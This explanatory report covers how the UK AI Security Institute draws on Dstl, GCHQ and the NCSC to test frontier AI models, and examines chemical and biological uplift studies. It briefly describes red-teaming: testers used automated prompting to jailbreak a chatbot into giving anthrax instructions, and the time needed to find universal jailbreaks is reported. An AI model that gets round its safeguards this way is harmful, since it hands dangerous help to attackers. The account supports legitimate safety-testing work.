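# The part of Dstl, GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre in UK testing of frontier AI models

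## What are the AI Security Institute, Dstl, GCHQ and the NCSC?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British government that studies advanced artificial intelligence and tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. For threats involving chemical weapons, biological weapons or cyber-attacks, AISI draws on older parts of the state that have dealt with them for decades. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's science agency. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the public, businesses and government on cyber defence, is part of GCHQ.

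Much of what these bodies do together is secret. The public sources are announcements, ministers' statements, technical reports and some press interviews, which identify the partners far more clearly than they describe what each one does.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile. The government set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher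 when he arrived in June 2023.

In November 2023 Sunak announced the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park. Eleven countries and the leading AI companies agreed there to collaborate on safety evaluations. By February 2024 the institute was reporting that it had begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested publicly available models in four areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems.

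Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, gave the institute its present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology explained in that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told the conference that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to be doing (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, published by the department). The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which was to work jointly with the Home Office.

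Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said security had been the focus from the start. The test areas of May 2024 mostly support what they said. Under its new name, the institute still researched more than what attackers might do with AI. In June 2026 it still listed work on whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how people can keep control of systems that do not, and how AI could influence people's views.

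In the release, the department wrote that the institute "will also partner" with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI, and that it would build on the NCSC's expertise. It also promised work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a public-private partnership, and with "the national security community". It did not mention GCHQ by name. The future tense leaves open whether Dstl's scientists were already helping before February 2025.

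### Who runs AISI now, and what it may do

AISI's host department has changed. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, broke up DSIT, which had housed the institute, and shared out its functions. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, responsibility for AISI was to move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. On 12 October 2026, AISI's website still described it as a research organisation within DSIT.

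Events since then fit the fact sheet. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson gave the government's response to a newspaper report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). Two weeks later, the Cabinet Office announced a change in AISI's leadership in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI therefore belongs to the Cabinet Office, although the fact sheet gave no date for the transfer of staff and budgets.

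The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new business department, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported. AISI also advises the Prime Minister directly. At the end of November 2026, Burnham asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

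The published figures on AISI's size are not quite consistent. In June 2026 AISI reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in all and £360 million of government money, which is presumably a total over several years, since it would last more than five years at the June rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out an additional £120 million from the autumn Budget but gave no period for it, so the new annual budget is unclear.

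AISI is not a regulator. It cannot approve or ban a model, and no law obliges a company to wait for its assessment. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI also cannot compel a developer to hand over a model and relies on companies' goodwill.

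AISI can report a worrying result to the developer and to the rest of government. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' defences, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. The company decides whether to release the model. Dstl, GCHQ and the NCSC have no power over releases either, so their help can make a test better informed but doesn't give AISI any more authority over the release.

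### The three older bodies

Dstl is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence, so it manages its own daily business and answers to defence ministers. It employs several thousand people across many fields of military science. Its headquarters are at Porton Down in Wiltshire, where government scientists have studied chemical warfare since 1916. Britain gave up its offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes in the 1950s, and the remaining work is on defensive tasks such as detecting agents, protecting people from them and treating casualties.

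The best-known recent example of that work came in March 2018, when Dstl's scientists identified the substance used to poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury as a Novichok nerve agent. They did not establish from the sample where the agent came from. Ministers blamed Russia based on that analysis and intelligence from other sources.

GCHQ, based in Cheltenham, works under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and answers to the Foreign Secretary. Under the Act, it may monitor and interfere with communications and electronic equipment to gather intelligence. The Act also gives it the job of advising the government and others on how to protect their information. The government publishes one combined budget for GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, without giving GCHQ's share.

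The NCSC opened in 2016 and does most of the protective work in public. It issues guidance, helps organisations through serious cyber-attacks and warns about possible future threats. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's release on the renaming describes it as the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". The government announces funding for particular NCSC projects, such as a £70 million centre for finding weaknesses in the country's systems, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) places at the NCSC. These sums don't show what the NCSC costs to run.

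The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so counting them as independent contributors to AI testing would count the same organisation twice. But an official account that mentions the NCSC is not evidence that the intelligence-gathering side of GCHQ took part.

### What the testers measure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because it is general-purpose, nobody, including its developer, has a complete list of what it can do, so people have to search for its dangerous abilities. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders test the model before the developer releases it. AISI and its American counterpart published early examples in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office spokesperson said, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

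Two kinds of test are easily confused. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In spring 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A safeguards test examines the measures that stop the released version of a model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way round those measures, and a "universal" jailbreak is a general method for getting round them.

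A New York Times reporter watched AISI staff test a chatbot. The staff asked it how to make anthrax as a weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and instructions.

Both kinds of result are necessary for judging a risk. Weak safeguards don't make a model dangerous if it has no useful information about anthrax, but if it does, its safety depends on how hard its strongest safeguard is to bypass. Safeguards have been getting harder to bypass. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, according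 to the same release.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 30 of another 100 complete it with a model's help, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a threefold improvement. A model's high score on a biology exam does not establish uplift, because the exam does not test whether the model helps people do more than they could with ordinary resources. A novice may be able to find the same facts with a quick search, or may fail at a step that no written answer can help with.

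### Classified information

The British government classifies information at three levels according to the harm a leak would do. OFFICIAL covers most of what the public sector produces, including much that is confidential, and staff mark material that needs more care OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. SECRET is for information that could, for example, seriously damage military capabilities or international relations if a capable and determined adversary obtained it. TOP SECRET is for the most sensitive material, where a leak could lead to widespread loss of life or threaten the security of the country or its allies. Each higher level has tighter rules on who may see the material, which computers may hold it and where people may discuss it.

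An unreleased AI model is a company's commercial secret, and the government's classification levels do not apply to it merely because it is valuable or dangerous. An official's assessment of the model can be classified, particularly if it draws on intelligence.

### Why a civilian institute would want these agencies

Ministers have given brief reasons. Kyle told the Munich conference that AISI's scientists were building on the NCSC's expertise to understand how AI could help people commit cyber-attacks. For Dstl, the release of the same day gives only the shared purpose of assessing risks from frontier AI and does not mention secret knowledge. The fuller case below is therefore an inference from the nature of the tests.

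AISI cannot run the decisive experiment, which would be to ask volunteers to build a biological weapon with and without a chatbot and count the successes. Testers have to rely on substitutes, such as written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and simulated networks, and someone has to judge how closely each substitute resembles the real thing. An outside chemist can tell whether a model's answer is sound chemistry, but will find it harder to tell whether the answer gets a would-be attacker past the point where real weapons programmes got stuck, because governments have kept many of those details secret. In cyber, a model's success against a simulated network means more if someone who has investigated real intrusions can say whether real defenders would have noticed.

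Specialists with access to secrets may also recognise dangers that others miss. If a model combines published facts into a method that only classified work had described, a tester who knows only the open literature could mark the answer as wrong or as harmless speculation. The expert's verdict then becomes sensitive too, because revealing which of five suggested methods works would help an attacker more than the five suggestions did.

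Much testing, however, needs no secret knowledge. AISI's team broke the chatbot's safeguards with an algorithm and persistence, and universities and private security firms have plenty of people who understand pathogens or computer networks. Knowledge of state weapons programmes could even mislead testers. Those programmes had large budgets and trained staff, whereas part of the worry about AI concerns people who have neither, and what stops a novice may be something a state laboratory never had to think about. Judgements based on secret evidence are also less credible, because outside scientists cannot check them. The case for involving the agencies is therefore strongest for the few questions that the open literature does not answer and where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

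## How are the agencies tied to the AI Security Institute?

British officials have said several times that AISI works with Dstl, the NCSC and GCHQ. A former GCHQ official ran the institute for about eleven months, and GCHQ's director has sat on its advisory board. None of the official statements gives the number of agency staff working with AISI, the cost of their work or the terms of any written agreement.

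### What officials have said about the partnerships

*Our Research Agenda* contains the AI Security Institute's (AISI) fullest list of partners. The document is undated, but AISI published it under its present name, and therefore after February 2025. AISI wrote that it had built partnerships with "segments of the UK government with expertise in AI and cyber risks", and named LASR, the NCSC, Dstl and "the national security community". It said these partnerships give it insight into existing threats, which helps it judge how a model's abilities could lead to real-world harm.

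When the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the institute's new name, it was still promising a partnership with Dstl. The agenda later described the partnership as one AISI had built. It lists Dstl as a source of expertise in AI and cyber, which is odd because the obvious reason to want Dstl's help is its knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. The wording may just be loose. AISI also left its work on "dual-use science" (research with both beneficial and harmful uses) out of the document, and wrote that some of its methods and objectives were too sensitive to publish. The agenda is therefore good evidence that the partnership exists, but not of what Dstl does in it. AISI is a little more specific about the NCSC and LASR, which help it identify the AI-assisted cyber-attacks that could do serious harm.

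"The national security community" is vaguer still, and AISI does not define it. It could cover MI5, MI6, GCHQ, military intelligence or the officials who support the National Security Adviser. The agenda alone does not show whether any part of GCHQ other than the NCSC takes part.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published on 18 December alongside AISI's first public overview of its test results, also describes the relationship. According to the factsheet, AISI cooperates closely with experts from the NCSC and "defence science agencies" to monitor developments, deal with cyber threats and strengthen resilience. These purposes do not include testing models, which the factsheet covers under a separate heading and attributes to AISI alone. Monitoring developments could still include helping with tests or reading the results, but this is unclear from the wording.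 The government did not name the defence science agencies. Dstl is almost certainly one of them and, despite the plural, may be the only one.

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in a speech on 13 October 2026 that MI5, GCHQ and MI6 were "working closely" with AISI on the risks from AI, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). Those risks included cyber-attacks, terrorists' use of AI and new biological weapons. McCallum has direct knowledge of the intelligence agencies, so his statement is strong evidence that GCHQ and AISI cooperate, but he did not say that GCHQ helps to test models.

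He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, citing Politico, reports that it will draw on expertise from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. MI5 already hosts similar centres for terrorism and for threats from foreign states. McCallum wanted the new centre to prevent agencies from producing conflicting assessments, and left the government to decide how to respond. AISI will therefore supply expertise to an intelligence agency, whereas its research agenda describes help going the other way.

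The day before McCallum's speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the government was still working out the details of this and other measures. The plan would bring AISI and the NCSC closer together on responding to incidents rather than on testing models.

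"Working closely" could mean a phone call every few months or ten scientists working full-time. A staff number or a budget would show which, and a written agreement would probably specify who may see a company's model and who controls the results. An attacker could learn something from the questions Dstl's chemists put to a model, but it's harder to see what an attacker would learn from the number of chemists, so secrecy explains the missing staff number less well.

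### The advisory board

GCHQ's director sat on the board from the start. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), published on 7 September, names seven initial members, three of them serving national security officials:

- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ;
- Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security;
- Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security.

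The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to organise the Bletchley summit and became the board's vice-chair. Hogarth explained that several risks from frontier AI related to national security. GCHQ had a senior link with the testers about 17 months before the government renamed the institute to emphasise security.

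When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, its board moved with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Hogarth thanked Keast-Butler and Collins by name in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report in 2024. He did not mention van Someren, but he was giving examples, not a full list.

The board's current membership is less clear. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute described its board as made up of "national security and machine learning leaders" and named only Bengio. The security members could be the same officials as in 2023, their successors or other people. Neither progress report names anyone from Dstl as a member.

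Keast-Butler was running GCHQ while she advised the institute, so her seat on the board connected the two organisations directly. Neither progress report records how often the board met, whether members discussed particular models or whether they saw test results before publication. If the board met only to discuss strategy, GCHQ's director could have sat on it without GCHQ taking part in any tests.

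### Directors and staff

Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's Chief AI Officer, replaced AISI's first director, Oliver Ilott, who had come from Downing Street, where he ran the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported the appointment, which AISI confirmed when asked. Beaumont had started a month before that report. Hersey (2025) covered the appointment on 24 October in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, so Beaumont probably started in September.

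According to his official UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he led an AI research laboratory, oversaw work on AI threats and managed crises during major terrorist incidents. He therefore knew the technology and the people in the agencies who worry about it. Transformer expected his appointment to strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies, and Hersey saw a move away from safety and towards security and defence. Both made these judgements when he arrived, and officials' later statements are too general to show whether the partnerships became stronger under him.

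In August 2026 AISI named Henry de Zoete as its new director. Beaumont, who had run the institute, was returning to a previous position at GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). If that is right, GCHQ now employs someone who knows the institute's methods, staff and dealings with companies. The claim rests on one trade publication, which did not say what the position was.

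De Zoete's background is in politics and business. He was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he had earlier advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and served as digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. He also co-founded a company that helped households with their bills. None of these accounts mentions a job in an intelligence agency.

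Nate Burnikell, who joined as chief strategy officer at the same time, had worked in several civilian departments. By 30 November he and de Zoete shared the title of director, which both used in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Of AISI's known directors, only Beaumont has a public record of working for GCHQ.

There is less evidence about staff below the directors. The New York Times profile, reprinted in The Indian Express, described AISI's staff as drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and as including weapons inspectors and code breakers. It gave no figures for how many came from each. In June 2026 AISI said that its policy, operations and strategy teams included people with experience in the national security community, and that its technical staff came from industry, academic and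 nonprofit laboratories. Both accounts can be true, since one person can have worked in several places, but they don't establish that former intelligence officers carry out the tests.

### Are agency staff on loan to AISI?

An employee who moves permanently to AISI brings knowledge from their old organisation. A secondment, or loan, is a closer tie because the employee keeps a job at the home organisation and normally returns to it. Beaumont's reported return to GCHQ is consistent with a secondment, but he may also have left one government job for another. None of the accounts of his appointment describes it as a secondment.

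In its recruitment advert *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) invited existing civil servants to apply on loan, with the terms to be agreed between the two departments. Dstl's scientists are civil servants, so they could presumably join this way. The advert also describes a chemistry and biology team of around 20 people that includes "government experts", but doesn't specify which part of government they came from. They could be Dstl scientists, health officials or policy specialists.

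The institute has been open about other secondments. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce named the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, as joining on secondment. There is no similar public announcement for Dstl, GCHQ or the NCSC, but these agencies rarely identify their staff, so they could have secondment arrangements that were never announced.

### Security clearance

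Government vetting determines which AISI staff could see the agencies' more sensitive material. Everyone who joins the civil service goes through a basic check of identity, employment history, right to work and criminal record. Security Check (SC) clearance adds a search of MI5's records and a credit check. It allows regular access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Developed Vetting (DV) adds a review of the applicant's finances and long interviews with the applicant and people who know them. It allows regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material.

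A person with security clearance also needs a work-related reason to see any particular secret. DV clearance alone would not give an AISI biologist the right to read Dstl's files on nerve agents.

AISI has required DV for at least one post in chemical and biological testing. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised for someone to lead research on specialised AI models in those fields and to develop tests and safeguards for them. The advert, *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models*, survives as a copy on a jobs website and states that the holder had to obtain and keep DV. The post was also "reserved", so only UK nationals could apply. DV was an exception to the advert's standard terms, which ask for the basic check and express a strong preference for candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check, a level below SC.

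The later advert for a workstream lead required only SC, although the job was more senior and involved co-leading the whole chemistry and biology team. Irish citizens could apply, as could many Commonwealth and EU citizens with the right to live and work in Britain. AISI gave no reason for the difference. DV takes longer and rules out more people, which is a serious drawback for an institute competing with AI companies for a small number of specialists. The other co-leader may also have held DV already.

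Together, the adverts suggest that AISI wanted at least one person in this field who could regularly work with TOP SECRET material, but did not think every leader needed to. They don't show who would supply the material. Nationality has not kept people out of sensitive work elsewhere in AISI. For example, Xander Davies, whose team attacks models' safeguards, is American. The number of AISI staff who hold SC or DV is unknown.

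### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is the only organisation in which Dstl, GCHQ, the NCSC and AISI all take part. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, launched it in November 2024 at a NATO conference on cyber defence in London. According to *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (Wood, 2024), the government provided £8.2 million in initial funding and invited companies to add more. The £8.2 million is about an eighth of AISI's annual funding in 2026.

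The other members in Wood's account are the Foreign Office, the science department, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs technology programmes and workspaces. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* gives a similar list but refers only to "intelligence agencies" and does not mention Dstl or AISI. It may not name every member, since it introduces the list with "including".

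Wood remarked that AISI seemed to do much of the same work as LASR, and the two do overlap. McFadden said LASR would assess the effect of AI on national security, which would also describe much of AISI's work. The Alan Turing Institute gives LASR a broader mission, to reduce risks "to and from AI". Risks to AI include attacks on AI systems. A researcher might, for example, study how an enemy could corrupt the data used to train a military image-recognition system, and then design a defence. That research could apply to many systems and might take years. When AISI tests a developer's model before release, it has to find out what one product can do, often quickly and under conditions agreed with the company. LASR is also meant to develop skills and turn research into commercial products, which are not purposes of a safety test.

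LASR's research can influence AISI's tests, because AISI consults LASR about which cyber-attacks to worry about. But neither the launch report nor the Turing Institute's description mentions LASR receiving unreleased models or testing them for developers. Membership of LASR shows that the agencies and AISI can work together on AI security through it, but is weak evidence that the agencies take part in AISI's tests.

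### The links compared

| Link | Source | Date | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's director and two other security officials on the advisory board | Frontier AI Taskforce; AI Security Institute | September 2023; 2024 | Strong for those years; present membership unknown |
| Dstl, GCHQ, the NCSC and AISI all involved in LASR | Wood | November 2024 | Fairly strong for membership; weak for testing developers' models |
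| DV and UK nationality required for a chemistry and biology post | AI Safety Institute | Undated; uses the name dropped in February 2025 | Fairly strong for the requirement, from a copied advert; no evidence of which secrets the holder saw |
| Partnerships with Dstl, the NCSC, LASR and "the national security community" | AI Security Institute | Undated; after February 2025 | Strong that they exist; little on what each partner does |
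| Former GCHQ Chief AI Officer as interim director | UK government; Transformer | About September 2025 to August 2026 | Strong for the appointment; his return to GCHQ rests on UKTN alone |
| NCSC and "defence science agencies" work closely with AISI | UK government | December 2025 | Strong for regular cooperation; testing not among the stated purposes |
| AISI staff with intelligence or national security backgrounds | The Indian Express; AI Security Institute | May and June 2026 | Fairly strong that there are some; no numbers |
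| Agency staff on loan to AISI | AI Security Institute | Undated; after February 2025 | Weak: AISI accepts civil servants on loan, but no loan from these agencies is confirmed |
| AISI and the NCSC to plan for incidents involving AI agents | Infosecurity Magazine | October 2026 | Fairly strong as a stated plan; concerns incidents, not testing |
| GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 work closely with AISI | Rediff | October 2026 | Strong for cooperation, from a named agency head; no details |
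| MI5's new assessment centre draws on AISI and the NCSC | UA.News | October 2026 | Moderate: a second-hand report about assessing threats |

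## What does Dstl contribute to chemical and biological testing?

A job advert that closed on 19 July 2026 is more specific about Dstl than the announcement of AISI's new name or AISI's research agenda. The advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, is for someone to manage the "technical interface" between AISI's chemistry and biology team and its partners in government. It names three partners: Dstl, the Ministry of Defence, and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which protects the public from infectious diseases and other health threats. The manager's work with them would include data sharing, joint technical work and establishing what access the team needed to classified computers.

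The advert is good evidence that Dstl is a research partner of the team. Other staff are responsible for communicating results, so the contacts described in the advert are about carrying out research. But the advert lists partners and activities separately, so Dstl may be involved in only some of the activities. It is also unclear whether the data goes to Dstl, comes from Dstl or both. The team studies specialised biological AI tools as well as frontier models, and the joint work could be on either. An advert also describes what an employer wants someone to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of finished work.

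### Experts inside AISI

AISI has some biological expertise of its own. According to its job advert *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which closed on 6 September 2026, the team already included virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and specialists in chemical and biological policy, alongside machine learning researchers and engineers. The new virologist would design tests, help to write the marking schemes and judge whether a model's answer was scientifically meaningful or only sounded plausible. Experience of working in or with Dstl was desirable, as was experience with a university, a public health body or a biotech company.

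The virologist role and AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* role both required DV clearance and had the same application deadline. Both application forms ask whether the candidate is a citizen of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. AISI gives no reason for the question, but it may expect these researchers to handle material that the allies share.

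Hiring security-cleared scientists could change what AISI wants from Dstl. A team with its own virologists needs less outside help with ordinary biology. It can also make more use of Dstl's classified knowledge, because its cleared staff can read the material and turn it into a test.

### Choosing a threat and breaking it into stages

Testers begin a chemical or biological evaluation by defining the harm they want to prevent, including who might attempt it, what training and money they have, and what they would be trying to make. They then divide the attacker's project into stages and ask where a model's help would make the most difference. A stage where capable people often fail, but could succeed with good advice, is a better choice than one that any textbook explains.

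Government experts were meant to influence these choices. In its advert for a workstream lead, the AI Security Institute asked for someone who would ensure that the team's research answered important policy questions and drew on relevant experts from across government. Dstl could plausibly provide such experts, but the advert does not name it, and UKHSA scientists or officials who work on weapons treaties would also fit the description.

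It is unknown whether Dstl helps divide a threat into stages. AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, and it left dual-use science out of its research agenda. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and covering models released up to that October, shows some of the stages. AISI tested whether models knew the relevant science, could help design biological material, could write instructions for laboratory work and could help when an experiment went wrong.

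All of these are also stages of legitimate research, and a university biologist could judge most of them. The published results do not cover how an attacker would obtain materials or use a finished weapon. AISI described those results as a subset of its chemistry and biology evaluations, so it may test these other stages privately. Few civilian scientists have studied them, so Dstl's knowledge would be harder to replace there.

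### Writing and marking the questions

AISI has two private test sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. They cover general knowledge, laboratory techniques, experimental design and the interpretation of results from scientific software. To find out how hard the questions were, AISI gave them to people with PhDs in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

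Models first outscored the biology experts at the beginning of 2024. By 2025 the best model scored about 61%, which was about 60% higher than the experts' 38%. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the best models scored a little over 80%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%.

The "PhD-level expert" baseline is slightly less demanding than it sounds. AISI counted four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent experience, and people with that background may have spent little time in a laboratory. Specialists also tend to know one part of a field well, whereas a model can draw on all of it. For some purposes, a small group of experts dividing the questions among themselves would be a fairer comparison.

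AISI also asked models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. AI models marked the protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that at least one essential component was missing. The first models to write feasible protocols appeared in late 2024. Other tests used photographs of problems a novice might meet in the laboratory, such as contamination or an unclear instrument reading. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on these, depending on the task, and models first outscored them in mid-2025.

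Models did less well at designing plasmids, which are rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the necessary genetic sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a design. Someone who knew enough to notice the models' mistakes might still have saved a lot of time, but a novice might have missed them.

AISI does not say who wrote the questions or the marking schemes, so it is unknown whether Dstl helped. It is more plausible that Dstl helped with marking, at least for answers about weapons that can't be judged from a textbook alone. The AI markers apply a scheme that people wrote, so an expert could greatly influence the marks by deciding what counts as an essential component, without reading a model's answers.

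Most of the detailed results are about biology. AISI published chemistry scores for the written questions, but the protocol results are for biological procedures. The published work is therefore a poor guide to the contribution of Dstl, which has studied chemical weapons for longer than anything else.

### Comparing people with and without a model

In its most widely quoted chemistry and biology result, AISI compared two groups of non-experts writing a protocol for recovering a virus, which means producing it from its genetic material. One group used frontier models and the other used only the internet. The model group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI did not give the groups' sizes or success rates alongside this figure.

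AISI reported its result as odds, which in statistics are different from the success rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely", which most readers would take to mean that the success rate was nearly five times as high.

The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 20 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. Multiplying this by 4.7 gives the odds for people with a model, which are 1.175 successes for every failure, or a success rate of 1.175 ÷ 2.175 = 54%. If the probability itself were 4.7 times as high, their success rate would be 94%.

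The difference depends on how many people succeed without a model:

| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate if the odds are 4.7 times as high | Success rate if the probability is 4.7 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 20% | 23.5% |
| 10% | 34% | 47% |
| 20% | 54% | 94% |
| 50% | 82% | Impossible (235%) |

The two readings give almost the same answer when success is rare, and Transformer's wording would then be close to correct, but they give very different answers when success is common. Without the internet group's success rate, nobody outside AISI can tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

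Even a reader who understands odds needs the missing rate. A rise from 1% to 4.5% has the same odds ratio as a rise from 20% to 54%, but the first means that three or four more people in every hundred succeed, and the second means that 34 more do. A government would probably draw very different conclusions about the danger in each case.

The result is still evidence of a large effect on writing protocols. A 20% success rate would rise to 41% at the low end of the confidence interval and 66% at the high end. AISI employs behavioural scientists who could run such a study, and it does not mention any role for Dstl.

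### A trial in a real laboratory

Writing a good protocol is easier than carrying it out. AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and were more likely to succeed the more they interacted with it. Its trends report gives no numbers for these studies and no results for novices without a model. These findings do not establish uplift, because some of the novices might have succeeded anyway.

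Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with the comparison missing from AISI's account. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models. The models were from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

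The participants' tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals and equipment but no protocols, and they had to work out which materials to use. The main measure of success was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

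Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The researchers also found no statistically significant difference on any individual task when they counted everyone who had joined the trial.

There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The group with models also had higher success rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks. After seeing the main results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small disadvantage and a large benefit.

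### Why the two studies can disagree

The simplest explanation is that the studies measured different things. AISI's volunteers had to produce a document, which models are good at writing. Participants in the trial also had to keep cells free of contamination, choose the right materials and notice when something was going wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

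The models also made mistakes that novices could not easily catch, though an expert might have corrected them. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to a model made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the correct ones.

The trial was also less informative than its size suggests, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore cannot rule out a moderate benefit.

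It does make a benefit as large as the one in AISI's writing study unlikely. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, about 25% of the people who had them, or 19 people, would have finished, but only four did. Unless the participants were very unlucky, most of the advantage models gave to people writing protocols did not carry over to people doing the work.

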